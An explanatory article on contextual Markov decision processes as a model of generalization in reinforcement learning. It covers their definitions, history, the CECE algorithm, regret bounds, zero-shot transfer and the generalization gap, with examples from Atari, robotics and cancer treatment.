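# Contextual Markov decision processes as a model of generalization in reinforcement learning

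## What does a contextual MDP describe that a single MDP does not?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. A contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP) models an agent that faces many versions of a task rather than one, such as different levels of a game or different patients with the same disease. A variable called the context determines which version the agent gets. Researchers mostly use the model to study generalization, which is whether a skill learned on some versions carries over to versions the agent has never encountered. Papers often shorten the name to CMDP, which also stands for "constrained MDP", a different model.

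### The single MDP

Contextual MDPs share most of their vocabulary with ordinary MDPs, and a textbook example illustrates the terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The *state* is the information about the present needed to predict what comes next, here the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. An *action* is a choice available to the agent, here a push left or right. Each action leads to a new state through a *transition*, which may be partly random. The agent also receives a *reward*, a single number, such as 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with the pole upright and ends when it falls or after a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* $H$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A *policy* $\pi(a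 \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

A Markov decision process (MDP) packs everything except the policy into one object:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \rho)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so, and $\rho$ is the probability distribution of the first state. The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on $T$: the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return,

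$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Where a task has no natural end, papers usually let the sum run forever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor.

All this assumes that the agent sees the state, and often it doesn't. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set $O$ of observations and a function $\phi$ that turns the state into what the agent actually sees:

$$(S, A, T, R, \rho, O, \phi), \qquad o_t = \phi(s_t)$$

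*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a row of four squares to show why memory is useful in a POMDP. The third square is the goal, and the other three are blank and look identical. A move east or west goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. Suppose an agent starts with equal odds on the three blank squares, moves east and still sees a blank square. It should now assign 10% to the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. If it moves east again and sees another blank square, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 74%, and the agent has good reason to turn back west. A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot make this inference, because every blank square gives the same observation.

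### Why one MDP cannot pose the question

If an agent is trained and tested in the same MDP, its test score estimates $J(\pi)$, the same quantity that training increased. A high score therefore shows only that the agent is good at that MDP. Testing in the training MDP was long the normal way to run experiments, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as customary for the most common benchmarks.

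How little such a score can mean became clear with Atari. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games and the most widely used testbed in the field, was at first fully deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same button presses always had the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, ran a program on it that they call the Brute. The Brute has no notion of aliens or ships. It stores a tree of the action sequences it has tried and what came of them, replays the best one so far, and now and then throws in a random action in the hope of finding something better. With 50 million frames of play it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, where DQN, a well-known neural-network agent, averaged 3,501. On Space Invaders it was 1,432 against 673. (On Freeway the Brute got almost nowhere.)

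Then Machado and colleagues made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new one. The Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell by about a tenth on Asterix and did not fall on Space Invaders.

Sticky buttons are a good way to stop agents from relying on replayed sequences, but a game with sticky buttons is still one MDP, and agents can still learn subtler shortcuts in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tests agents trained with the same 25% stickiness on altered versions of their games, most of them easier than the original. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play very well by watching the paddle. Freezing the opponent while the ball travels back doesn't make the game harder for a person,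 but it removes the agent's cue. Across 15 games with one alteration each, human volunteers improved on 13, while IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents compared, lost more than half its performance on 10. These counts are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because Blüml and colleagues picked alterations on which most agents did badly. They do show that an agent can score well in the original game and still fail in this way.

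In the original Pong, though, watching the paddle is not a mistake, because the policy earns a high return and return is the only standard an MDP contains. To count the policy as a failure, an evaluator has to introduce a second game and specify which other games are fair to use.

An agent may meet unfamiliar states even in the MDP it trained in, and classical reinforcement learning used the word "generalization" for this case, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These states are unfamiliar because the agent has practised too little. If it keeps training under the policy it will use at test time, it will meet them about as often as it does in the test. By contrast, an agent that trains only against a moving paddle will never meet a frozen one, however long it practises.

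### A family of MDPs

The contextual MDP supplies the other games. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined it as a function that assigns an MDP to each context $c$ in a set $C$, with the states and actions common to all of them. Most later work adds a probability distribution $p(c)$ over the contexts:

$$c \;\mapsto\; \mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, \rho_c), \qquad c \sim p(c)$$

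An episode now begins one stage earlier than before. The environment draws a context $c$ from $p(c)$, then a first state from $\rho_c$, and from there on the episode runs as in any MDP, with transitions from $T_c$ and rewards from $R_c$. If $J(\pi; c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $\mathcal{M}(c)$, the agent's goal is to maximize the average over contexts,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J(\pi; c)\big].$$

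A single MDP is the special case in which $C$ has one element.

Because all members of the family share $S$ and $A$, the same policy can run in each of them. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosens this a little by letting the context also determine which of the shared actions the agent may use in a given state. The definition doesn't otherwise require the members to resemble one another, and Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a family in which nothing learned on some contexts helps on the rest. The definition also doesn't specify whether the agent can see $c$. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the literature partly by this, into work on visible contexts from a finite set, visible contexts from a continuous range, and hidden contexts.

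The subscripts in the formula mark the places where the context can act.

The context sets the starting state, or the level in a game, through $\rho_c$. For example, a robot may have to escape a new maze in each episode. If the state includes both the wall layout and the robot's position, the context picks the layout, and the rules of movement are the same in every maze. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the level seed, a single number that determines the whole level. If the state in the maze example instead includes only the robot's position, the walls have to go into $T_c$, because whether a step north succeeds then depends on the maze.

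The context sets the dynamics through $T_c$. If the pole on the cart is longer, the same push from the same state leads to a different next state, because a long pole tips over more slowly than a short one.

The context sets the rewards through $R_c$. A delivery robot may earn its reward at the kitchen in one episode and at the front door in the next, while the robot and the building stay the same.

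The formula above leaves out the last possibility, that a context changes what the agent observes but not the underlying environment, as when somebody moves the camera that films the cart. To allow for this, each member of the family needs a set of observations and its own observation function $\phi_c$, which makes it a POMDP. Kirk and colleagues include this in their definition but still call the members MDPs, as most people do.

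Real problems tend to combine these kinds of variation. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the location sets the starting state, the road surface sets the dynamics, the destination sets the rewards, and the weather and light determine what the sensors pick up.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the treatment of advanced prostate cancer, where a clinician decides every 28 days whether to give or pause a drug. The state is the number of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells in the tumour, and an episode lasts 65 visits, about five years. The context is the patient, described by four numbers: the starting count of each kind of cell, how strongly the sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones, and a factor for how fast both kinds grow. The starting counts belong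 to $\rho_c$ and the other two numbers to $T_c$. The clinician sees neither these numbers nor the later cell counts, only a blood marker that tracks the size of the tumour. A single MDP would describe one patient, but a clinic wants a policy for patients beyond the 17 in the pilot trial of this kind of on-and-off treatment.

### An example with two contexts

A much smaller case is easier to reason about. At the start of each episode the environment flips a fair coin, which makes the context $c$ either 0 or 1. At each of 10 steps the agent picks 0 or 1, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever its pick equals the context and 0 otherwise. In symbols, $C = A = \{0, 1\}$, $p(0) = p(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, $H = 10$, there is one state that never changes, and

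$$R_c(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = c \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq c. \end{cases}$$

The two MDPs differ only in their rewards. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp (2026) uses a similar example, with a reward of 1 when action and context differ, to show that the same action in the same state can have opposite results. How much reward an agent can collect over the 10 steps depends on whether it is told $c$ and, if not, on whether it can remember its earlier rewards.

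### Why the context stays fixed within an episode

The coin in this example is flipped once per episode. If it were flipped again at every step, the reward on the first step would give no information about the second, and the two MDPs would become a single MDP with a random payoff. More generally, any quantity that affects what happens next and can change during an episode, by chance or through the agent's actions, is by definition part of the state, and $T$ has to describe how it changes. If the context could change in this way, the family would become one large MDP, and it would no longer be possible to train on some members and test on others. Kirk and colleagues include the context in the state, so their definition also has to require that $T$ give zero probability to any change of context.

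Hallak and colleagues ask why one shouldn't add a constant, such as a diabetes patient's age, to the state. This is possible, but it produces a set of disconnected chains, because no sequence of actions leads from one age to another within an episode. With two contexts, the merged transition table has twice as many rows and columns as the table for one context, and half of its entries must be zero. The merged table also obscures the fact that both halves describe the same states.

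Something can stay fixed for a whole episode and still not count as a context. A simulator generates its random events from a seed, so one could call the seed the context and treat every chance event in the episode as settled in advance. Kirk and colleagues reject this because nobody controls the randomness outside a simulator.

Biedenkapp thinks it is a mistake to require the context to stay fixed within an episode, calling the requirement "fundamentally misaligned with how intelligence operates in the real world". One of his examples is a robot that steps off a paved path onto the grass to let a pedestrian pass. The friction under its feet changes abruptly in the middle of an episode, then stays roughly constant until the robot steps back. To satisfy the definition, one can include friction in the state or start a new episode when the robot changes surface. Neither is very natural, and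 including friction in the state gives up the convenience of treating each surface as its own MDP.

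## Where did the model come from, and why do papers define it differently?

The 2015 definition grew out of a problem in web advertising. Hallak and colleagues consider a large website that chooses articles and ads for its visitors. How a visitor moves through the site depends on traits such as age, gender and location, and the site can choose better when it has this information. Often it doesn't, because the visitor is new or several people share a device. The site then has to infer the type of visitor from the clicks while deciding what to show next. In the model, the visitor's type is the context and a visit is an episode.

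Hallak and colleagues took the word "context" from research on bandits, which are decision problems that end after the agent picks one of several options and receives a reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees information that helps it choose, such as a user's profile. The contextual MDP extends this to problems in which an action also affects what happens later.

In a contextual bandit the agent sees the context, but Hallak and colleagues mostly study the case in which it doesn't. Their definition also allows visible contexts, but they set that case aside because an agent that sees which of $K$ contexts it is in can learn $K$ separate MDPs. This doesn't work for a continuous range of contexts, which *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) later studied. Hallak and colleagues also don't assume a probability distribution over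 contexts, so the environment may choose each episode's context at random, adversarially, or in any other way.

### Cluster, explore, classify, exploit

Hallak and colleagues propose an algorithm called CECE, named after its four steps. It assumes that the agent knows the number of contexts $K$, and in their analysis the contexts differ only in their transition probabilities. Episodes come in batches. The agent clusters once per batch and takes the other three steps in every episode.

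1. **Cluster.** For each past episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It sorts the episodes into $K$ groups with similar estimates and pools the counts within each group, which gives it $K$ estimated MDPs.
2. **Explore.** When a new episode begins, the agent acts at random for $m$ steps.
3. **Classify.** It compares the transitions it has just seen with the $K$ estimated MDPs and picks the closest.
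4. **Exploit.** It follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends.

These are the simplest versions of the steps, and Hallak and colleagues expect others to replace them with better ones. Their guarantee also needs strong assumptions. Every context must appear in at least a fixed share of episodes, any two contexts must differ noticeably for every action in every state, and every episode must be long enough to try every action in every state many times.

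The last assumption is demanding. Hallak and colleagues tested the clustering step alone on random MDPs with 5 contexts, 100 states and 2 actions. Clustering failed completely when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps, and it succeeded almost every time at 8,000. An episode of 4,000 steps averages about 20 tries of each action in each state. Few website visits last 4,000 clicks, and adding more episodes didn't help when they were too short.

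*Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2013), a close predecessor of CECE, also has an agent cluster its early tasks and then work out which cluster each new task belongs to. The agent keeps a list of candidate MDPs and removes one when the evidence against it is strong enough, rather than setting aside a fixed number of steps to identify the cluster. It can tell two MDPs apart even if they differ for only one action in one state, as long as it has time to reach that state.

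### Why the regret grows with every episode

Hallak and colleagues judge CECE by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark. Their benchmark is an agent that knows the context from the start of each episode and follows the best policy for it. Suppose a batch has $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; N\Big[\delta_1 H + (1-\delta_1)\big(\delta_2 H + (1-\delta_2)(m + \zeta)\big)\Big].$$

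Here $\delta_1$ is the probability that the clustering is wrong, and $\delta_2$ is the probability that the agent then assigns an episode to the wrong MDP. Either mistake can make the agent lose the reward of a whole episode, which is at most $H$. If neither mistake happens, the agent loses at most $m$ while it explores, plus $\zeta$ because its estimate of the MDP is slightly inaccurate.

If all three errors were zero, the bound would still be $Nm$, because the agent has to identify each new visitor's type however well it knows the $K$ types. In another experiment, this took 600 of the 2,000 steps in every episode.

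Better exploration can reduce the reward lost per episode but usually can't eliminate the loss. In the coin example from the previous section, an agent that knows both MDPs perfectly still has to guess on the first step. It guesses wrong half the time, so its regret after $N$ episodes is $N/2$ on average. The loss disappears only if the same first actions are best in every context.

In a single MDP, researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. With hidden contexts and this benchmark, even a perfect algorithm would usually fail that test. Hallak and colleagues recognize the problem and leave a better definition of regret to future work. One option they mention is a benchmark agent that must also infer the context. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues later used such a benchmark in *RL for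 Latent MDPs* (2021).

### The context as part of the state

The second definition, from Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues' *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), combines the family into a single MDP whose state has two parts, $s_t = (c, s'_t)$. The context $c$ stays constant during an episode, while $s'_t$ can change at every step. Kirk and colleagues build on this definition but make the process a POMDP, so the observation function determines whether the agent sees $c$.

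It is easy to translate one definition into the other. To turn a family into a single process, attach the context to every state as a label:

$$\bar S = S \times C, \qquad \bar\rho(s, c) = p(c)\,\rho_c(s), \qquad \bar R\big((s,c),a\big) = R_c(s,a),$$

$$\bar T\big((s',c') \mid (s,c),a\big) = \begin{cases} T_c(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } c' = c \\ 0 & \text{if } c' \neq c. \end{cases}$$

The observation function returns $(s,c)$ if the agent sees the context and only $s$ if it doesn't. Holding $c$ fixed recovers the original $T_c$, $R_c$ and $\rho_c$. A policy earns the same expected return in both versions. In the coin example, the single state becomes two states, labelled 0 and 1, and the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode. If the context is hidden, the two states look the same to the agent, like the blank squares in the four-square example.

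The translation needs a distribution $p(c)$ and a rule for what the agent sees, neither of which the 2015 definition includes. If an adversary chooses the contexts, there is no $p(c)$. Modi and colleagues, who also allow an adversary, point out that in the merged version the adversary would choose the starting state, a case that the usual guarantees for learning in MDPs don't cover.

Hallak and colleagues object to the merged version because its state space splits into disconnected chains. In practice, this makes planning less efficient. As Modi and colleagues note, an algorithm that treats the merged process as an ordinary MDP does not use the fact that the context never changes. It plans for every combination of state and context, when it could plan for one context at a time.

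Ghosh, Kirk and their colleagues wanted instead to state precisely what it means to train on some contexts and test on others. The disconnected chains are useful for this because no action leads from one context to another. An agent that begins every training episode in one of 200 Procgen levels can never reach a 201st, so training on a subset of the contexts just means restricting where episodes may start.

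Putting the context in the state also makes it possible to describe partly visible contexts. In Kirk and colleagues' example, a doctor knows a patient's medical history but not everything else that affects how the patient will respond to treatment. An observation function can reveal the medical history and hide the unknown factors, whereas the 2015 definition has no way to specify what the agent sees.

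Sometimes the context is the main thing the agent has to look at. In a test problem that Ghosh and colleagues use, the context is a picture of a piece of clothing, and the agent keeps guessing the type of clothing until it answers correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. It is more natural to treat the picture as part of the state, though one could also describe the problem as a family with a separate MDP for every picture.

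### Other names for similar models

Both definitions have precedents. Three years before the contextual MDP paper, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, put a hidden, unchanging variable in the state. They studied how to protect the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how a population would respond to four possible management actions. Chadès and colleagues assume that one of the models is correct and remains so, and they look for the policy that does best while the managers learn which one it is. They call this a hidden-model MDP.

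Kwon and colleagues list several earlier names for what they call a latent MDP, including hidden-model MDP, multi-task reinforcement learning and contextual MDP. The table compares these models, along with the hidden-parameter MDP, which goes back to *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013).

| Name | Finitely many contexts? | Does the agent see the context? | Drawn from a distribution? |
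|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-model MDP | Yes | No | The agent starts with a belief about which model is correct |
| Multi-task RL, as in Brunskill and Li | Yes | No | Yes, but the agent doesn't know the distribution |
| Multi-model MDP | Yes | No | The designer gives each model a weight |
| Concurrent MDP | Yes | No | The designer gives each scenario a weight |
| Latent MDP | Yes | No | Yes, at the start of each episode |
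| Hidden-parameter MDP | Usually not; the context is a vector of numbers | No | Yes |

The mathematics is similar, but the last column can mean quite different things. A latent MDP draws a new context for every episode. There is only one finch population, so the probabilities in that problem represent the managers' beliefs. In a multi-model MDP, the weights can represent how far a designer trusts conflicting sources of medical data, and the aim is often a single memoryless policy that does well on the weighted average. "Multi-task reinforcement learning" is also a broad term for training on several tasks, and in much of that work the agent is told which task it faces.

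### Two terms that are easy to confuse

A *contextual decision process* is a different model from a contextual MDP. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) uses "context" for what the agent bases its decision on at each step, so the context usually changes throughout the episode. It can be the current state in an MDP, the last four frames in an Atari game, or the entire history so far in a POMDP.

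Jiang and colleagues note that their usage differs from Hallak's, and they trace it to contextual bandits. Both usages can be right, because a bandit episode has only one step, so a context that arrives once per episode also arrives once per step. The two differ only when episodes are longer. The terms are still easy to mix up. Kwon and colleagues, for example, describe contextual decision processes as a setting in which the agent receives the context at the beginning of the episode, which fits Modi and colleagues' model better than Jiang's.

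The other clash is over the abbreviation CMDP, which can also mean *constrained MDP*, a single MDP with a limit on some cost. For example, a robot might have to reach its destination as fast as possible while keeping its expected number of collisions below a threshold. The two literatures do overlap. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on both constrained MDPs and generalizing across contexts. Biedenkapp writes cMDP for the contextual kind, but many papers use capitals for both. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the definition, since a contextual MDP includes a set of contexts and a constrained MDP includes a cost and a limit.

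### Usage in 2026

Recent papers tend to combine the two definitions, writing the model as a family of MDPs, as Hallak and colleagues did, and splitting the contexts into training and test sets, as Kirk and colleagues did. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines a family of MDPs with one set of contexts for training and two for testing. According to *Before We Adapt* (2026), most work on zero-shot generalization, which means performing well in new contexts without further training, treats the context as a property of the environment that stays fixed during an episode.

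Papers differ more on whether the agent sees the context. *MATE* (Hwang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as unobserved and describes the contextual MDP as a special case of a POMDP. The hypernetworks paper's definition doesn't specify whether the agent sees the context. Vocabulary also differs slightly. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) reserves "context" for the parameters and "task" for the environment they produce, while other authors use the two words more loosely.

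A few authors drop the requirement that the context stay fixed. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a "latent time-varying contextual MDP", in which a hidden context such as the wind can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on its previous value. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) likewise allows the hidden parameter in a hidden-parameter MDP to change during an episode. Under the definitions of Hallak, Ghosh and Kirk, such a variable belongs to the changing part of the state, and a model that includes it is a more general POMDP.

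## How does the model state the problem of generalizing from training to test?

Because the context stays fixed during an episode, an experimenter can train an agent in some contexts and test it in others. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem *zero-shot policy transfer*.

### Restricting the family

Take a contextual MDP $\mathcal{M}$ with context set $C$ and distribution $p(c)$, and pick a subset $C' \subseteq C$. The restriction $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$ is the same family, except that every episode now gets its context from $C'$, with probability

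$$p_{C'}(c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(c)}{\sum_{k \in C'} p(k)} & \text{if } c \in C' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing the probabilities in each set by their sum makes them add up to one again. Suppose the pole on the cart comes in four lengths, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent trains only on the first two lengths and is tested on the other two, the training probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7, and the test probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

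A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a contextual MDP, a training set $C_{\text{train}}$, a test set $C_{\text{test}}$ and a limit on how much the agent may practise. The agent interacts only with $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$. Its goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return on $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}$,

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{C_{\text{test}}}}\big[J(\pi; c)\big].$$

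The training return $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ is the same average over the training contexts. The agent can estimate $J_{\text{train}}$ but not $J_{\text{test}}$, even though $J_{\text{test}}$ is the one that matters.

Both returns are averages, so a policy can score well while failing badly in a few rare contexts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this average-case objective with that of robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

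Kirk and colleagues allow the sets of training and test contexts to overlap. Other papers, such as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), require them to be disjoint, so that an agent can't earn test reward by remembering a training context.

The definition also weights both sets by the same $p(c)$, so it cannot describe an agent that practises mostly with short poles and then faces mostly long ones, if both lengths occur in both phases. It also fails when $p(c)$ is continuous and the experimenter trains on a finite list of contexts, because the list then has total probability zero. Many papers avoid both problems by using separate distributions for training and testing. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, draws training contexts from $p_{\text{train}}(c)$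 and test contexts from $p_{\text{eval}}(c)$.

### Where the contexts come from

In the mildest case, the experimenter draws the training and test contexts at random from the same distribution. The agent can still do much worse in the test. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy trained on a few contexts typically overfits to them, wherever they came from. The obvious remedy is to train on more contexts, and the next section covers how many an agent needs.

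The test contexts may also come from a different distribution. Widening the training distribution to cover them doesn't always help. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks while varying mass, friction and other physical properties. In one set of tests, the masses were 15 to 30% above or below their normal values. "Narrow" training stayed within 15% of normal, while "broad" training went up to 30%. Broad training did not consistently do better. On a task called finger-spin, narrow training did well even though all the test contexts lay outside its range. Hamed and colleagues' explanation is that a wider range is harder to learn and leaves less practice for each part of it. They tested only the best training run of each kind, so their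 results are better evidence of what each kind of training can achieve than of what it usually achieves.

Sometimes the learner can also choose which contexts to train on, which Kirk and colleagues call a controllable context. The learner can change $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ during training, as long as contexts outside $C_{\text{train}}$ keep probability zero. The test objective stays the same.

*Unsupervised environment design* uses this freedom. A program called the teacher picks levels for the agent, called the student. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the teacher's task as producing a sequence of distributions over the environment's parameters. The teacher may favour levels with high learnability, which is $q(1-q)$ for a level that the agent solves with probability $q$. This score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.05 at 95%, and zero for a level that the agent always or never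 solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that if the teacher assigns all levels equal value, the method reduces to *domain randomization*, which draws training contexts at random.

It is unclear how much choosing training contexts carefully helps. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, and none was among the best on every robot and every set of test terrains. On the Go1 robot, agents trained on uniformly random terrain managed 35% of a set of mild random terrains. Agents trained only on very easy random terrain managed 62%, about as many as agents whose terrain got harder as they improved. But on stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that no agent had trained on, the easy-terrain agents managed 39% and the agents with rising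 difficulty managed 46%.

### What an agent may still do during the test

Zero-shot transfer rules out further training in the test contexts, but the policy can still adapt within a test episode, because Kirk and colleagues let it depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. The rule for acting is fixed, but it can include instructions of the form "if this happens, do that".

The coin example shows the difference. The agent makes 10 picks and earns 1 for each that equals a hidden context of 0 or 1. Suppose it trains only in context 0 and is tested only in context 1. The policy "always pick 0" earns 10 in training and 0 in the test. The policy "start with 0, and switch if that earns nothing" also earns 10 in training, but it earns 9 in the test. Neither policy changes between training and test. Since both earn the same in training, training does not favour the better one.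 If the agent trained equally often in both contexts, the first policy would average 5 and the second 9.5, so training would favour switching.

Deep-learning agents can learn such rules using a network with memory. Xie and colleagues use one that processes the patient's past blood tests and treatments. The method in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* compresses the most recent steps into eight numbers that stand in for the hidden context. This lets the agent adapt during the test without further training.

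The objective counts the return of a single episode, so the agent can't use one test episode to prepare for the next. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) also study the easier problem in which the agent can. Kirk and colleagues defend the stricter version partly for safety reasons. In high-stakes uses, people may want to verify a policy before they deploy it, and they would have to repeat this expensive process after every update. Even an agent that keeps learning after deployment has to behave acceptably in its first episode.

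### Test return and the generalization gap

Besides the test return, many papers report the generalization gap,

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

The two measures can disagree about which policy is best. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B has the highest test return, with A a close second and C far behind, but C has the smallest gap between training and test return and A has the largest. C may be choosing actions at random, which usually works equally badly everywhere. Making A worse in training until its return there fell to 6 would also reduce its gap to zero, without improving its test return.

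Another defect of the gap is that it also reflects differences in difficulty between the training and test contexts. Xie and colleagues trained a cancer treatment policy on a mixed population of simulated patients. In new patients from the same population, the policy held off progression for an average of 61 months in the third of patients with the smallest share of drug-resistant cells, and 36 months in the third with the largest. An experimenter who trained on the first group and tested on the second could therefore find a large gap even if the policy treated both groups as well as possible. If the test contexts are easier than the training contexts, the gap can be negative.

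The gap is still useful for diagnosis. Since the test return equals the training return minus the gap, a developer can improve the test return by raising the training return or shrinking the gap. Policy A already does well in training but loses a third of its return in new contexts, so more varied training contexts may help. Policy C has not even learned the training contexts. When a benchmark differs a lot from the intended application, Kirk and colleagues would sometimes prefer an algorithm with a smaller gap to one with a higher test return, because its training performance may better predict its performance once deployed. This assumes that a small gap on the benchmark means a small gap elsewhere, which is far from certain. In general, they recommend judging algorithms by test return and using the gap as a secondary measure, for example to break ties.

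Some theoretical papers use nearly the same name for a different quantity. Wang and colleagues' "zero-shot generalization gap" is the average return of the best single policy minus that of the policy in question, over the same distribution of contexts. If the best policy earned 8 in the test contexts above, A, B and C would have gaps of 2, 1.5 and 6 by this definition, so they would rank in the same order as by test return.

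### Robots and patients

When a robot learns in simulation and then has to work in reality, the context is the list of physical quantities that may differ between the two, such as mass, friction, motor strength and the delay before a command takes effect. $C_{\text{train}}$ contains the settings of the simulator and $C_{\text{test}}$ the real conditions. The context affects the dynamics, and often the starting state and the camera images too, but usually not the reward. An experimenter can read its value in the simulator but normally not on the real robot, so a policy that needs the context as an input may be of little use. Domain randomization widens $C_{\text{train}}$ in the hope that reality will resemble some part of it. Kirk and colleagues warn that if there is only one real robot to test on, a method can become tuned to that one context and fail in similar ones.

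In medicine, the context is the patient. A doctor can often see part of it, such as the medical history, but in Xie and colleagues' cancer model all of it is hidden. In one experiment, $C_{\text{train}}$ was a broad population of invented patients, and $C_{\text{test}}$ was 32 simulated patients fitted to the records of real ones. The policy held off progression for 48.6 months on average, against 48.4 months for a policy trained on variations of the 32 patients and 25.3 months for the rule used in the pilot trial. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because the training and test patients were simulated with the same equations, and all 32 test patients had the same competition and growth parameters, which lay well inside the training ranges. Real tumours may not follow the equations so closely.

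### Why the definition guarantees nothing

The definition does not require the test contexts to be related to the training contexts. A small change to the coin example shows how badly an agent can generalize when they are unrelated. The new version keeps the 10 steps and the two possible picks, but gives every context its own answer key, a list of ten 0s and 1s. At step $t$ the agent earns 1 if its pick matches the $t$-th entry and 0 otherwise. The state is the current step number.

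Suppose the agent practises until it has learned the keys of all the training contexts and earns 10 in each. A fair coin flip then sets each entry in the keys of the test contexts, none of which the agent has practised on. Whatever it learned in training, each of its picks is right with probability one half, so its expected test return is 5, while a policy that followed the test keys would earn 10. Showing the agent the context doesn't help, because it has never seen the matching key. Remembering the episode doesn't help either, because the earlier entries carry no information about the next one.

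This is a valid contextual MDP. Every learning algorithm, however long it trains, averages 5 over all possible test keys, so it must earn 5 or less for some of them. Proving a higher guarantee requires an assumption that links the test contexts to the training contexts and rules out such families.

One such assumption is that the training and test MDPs are drawn from the same distribution. Ye and colleagues' algorithm then finds, with enough samples, a policy whose average return is close to that of the best single policy. But even the best single policy may have a low return. For example, it earns only about 5 if there are very many random answer keys and the agent can't see which one applies. Ye and colleagues also use MDPs that call for opposite actions to prove that a memoryless policy that can't see the context can't always come close to the best return in each MDP.

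Other results assume that the MDPs are related. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume that the dynamics and rewards change smoothly with a visible context, and that the agent knows how fast they change at a single training context $c_0$. The agent can then extrapolate to a nearby context $c$. For a fixed policy, the error in the agent's estimate of future reward is at most proportional to $\|c - c_0\|^2$. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) relies instead on the physical principle that two systems of different size or weight can behave identically once their quantities are rescaled. A policy for one can then be rescaled to suit the other. If the systems still behave differently after rescaling, the rescaled policy may not be optimal.

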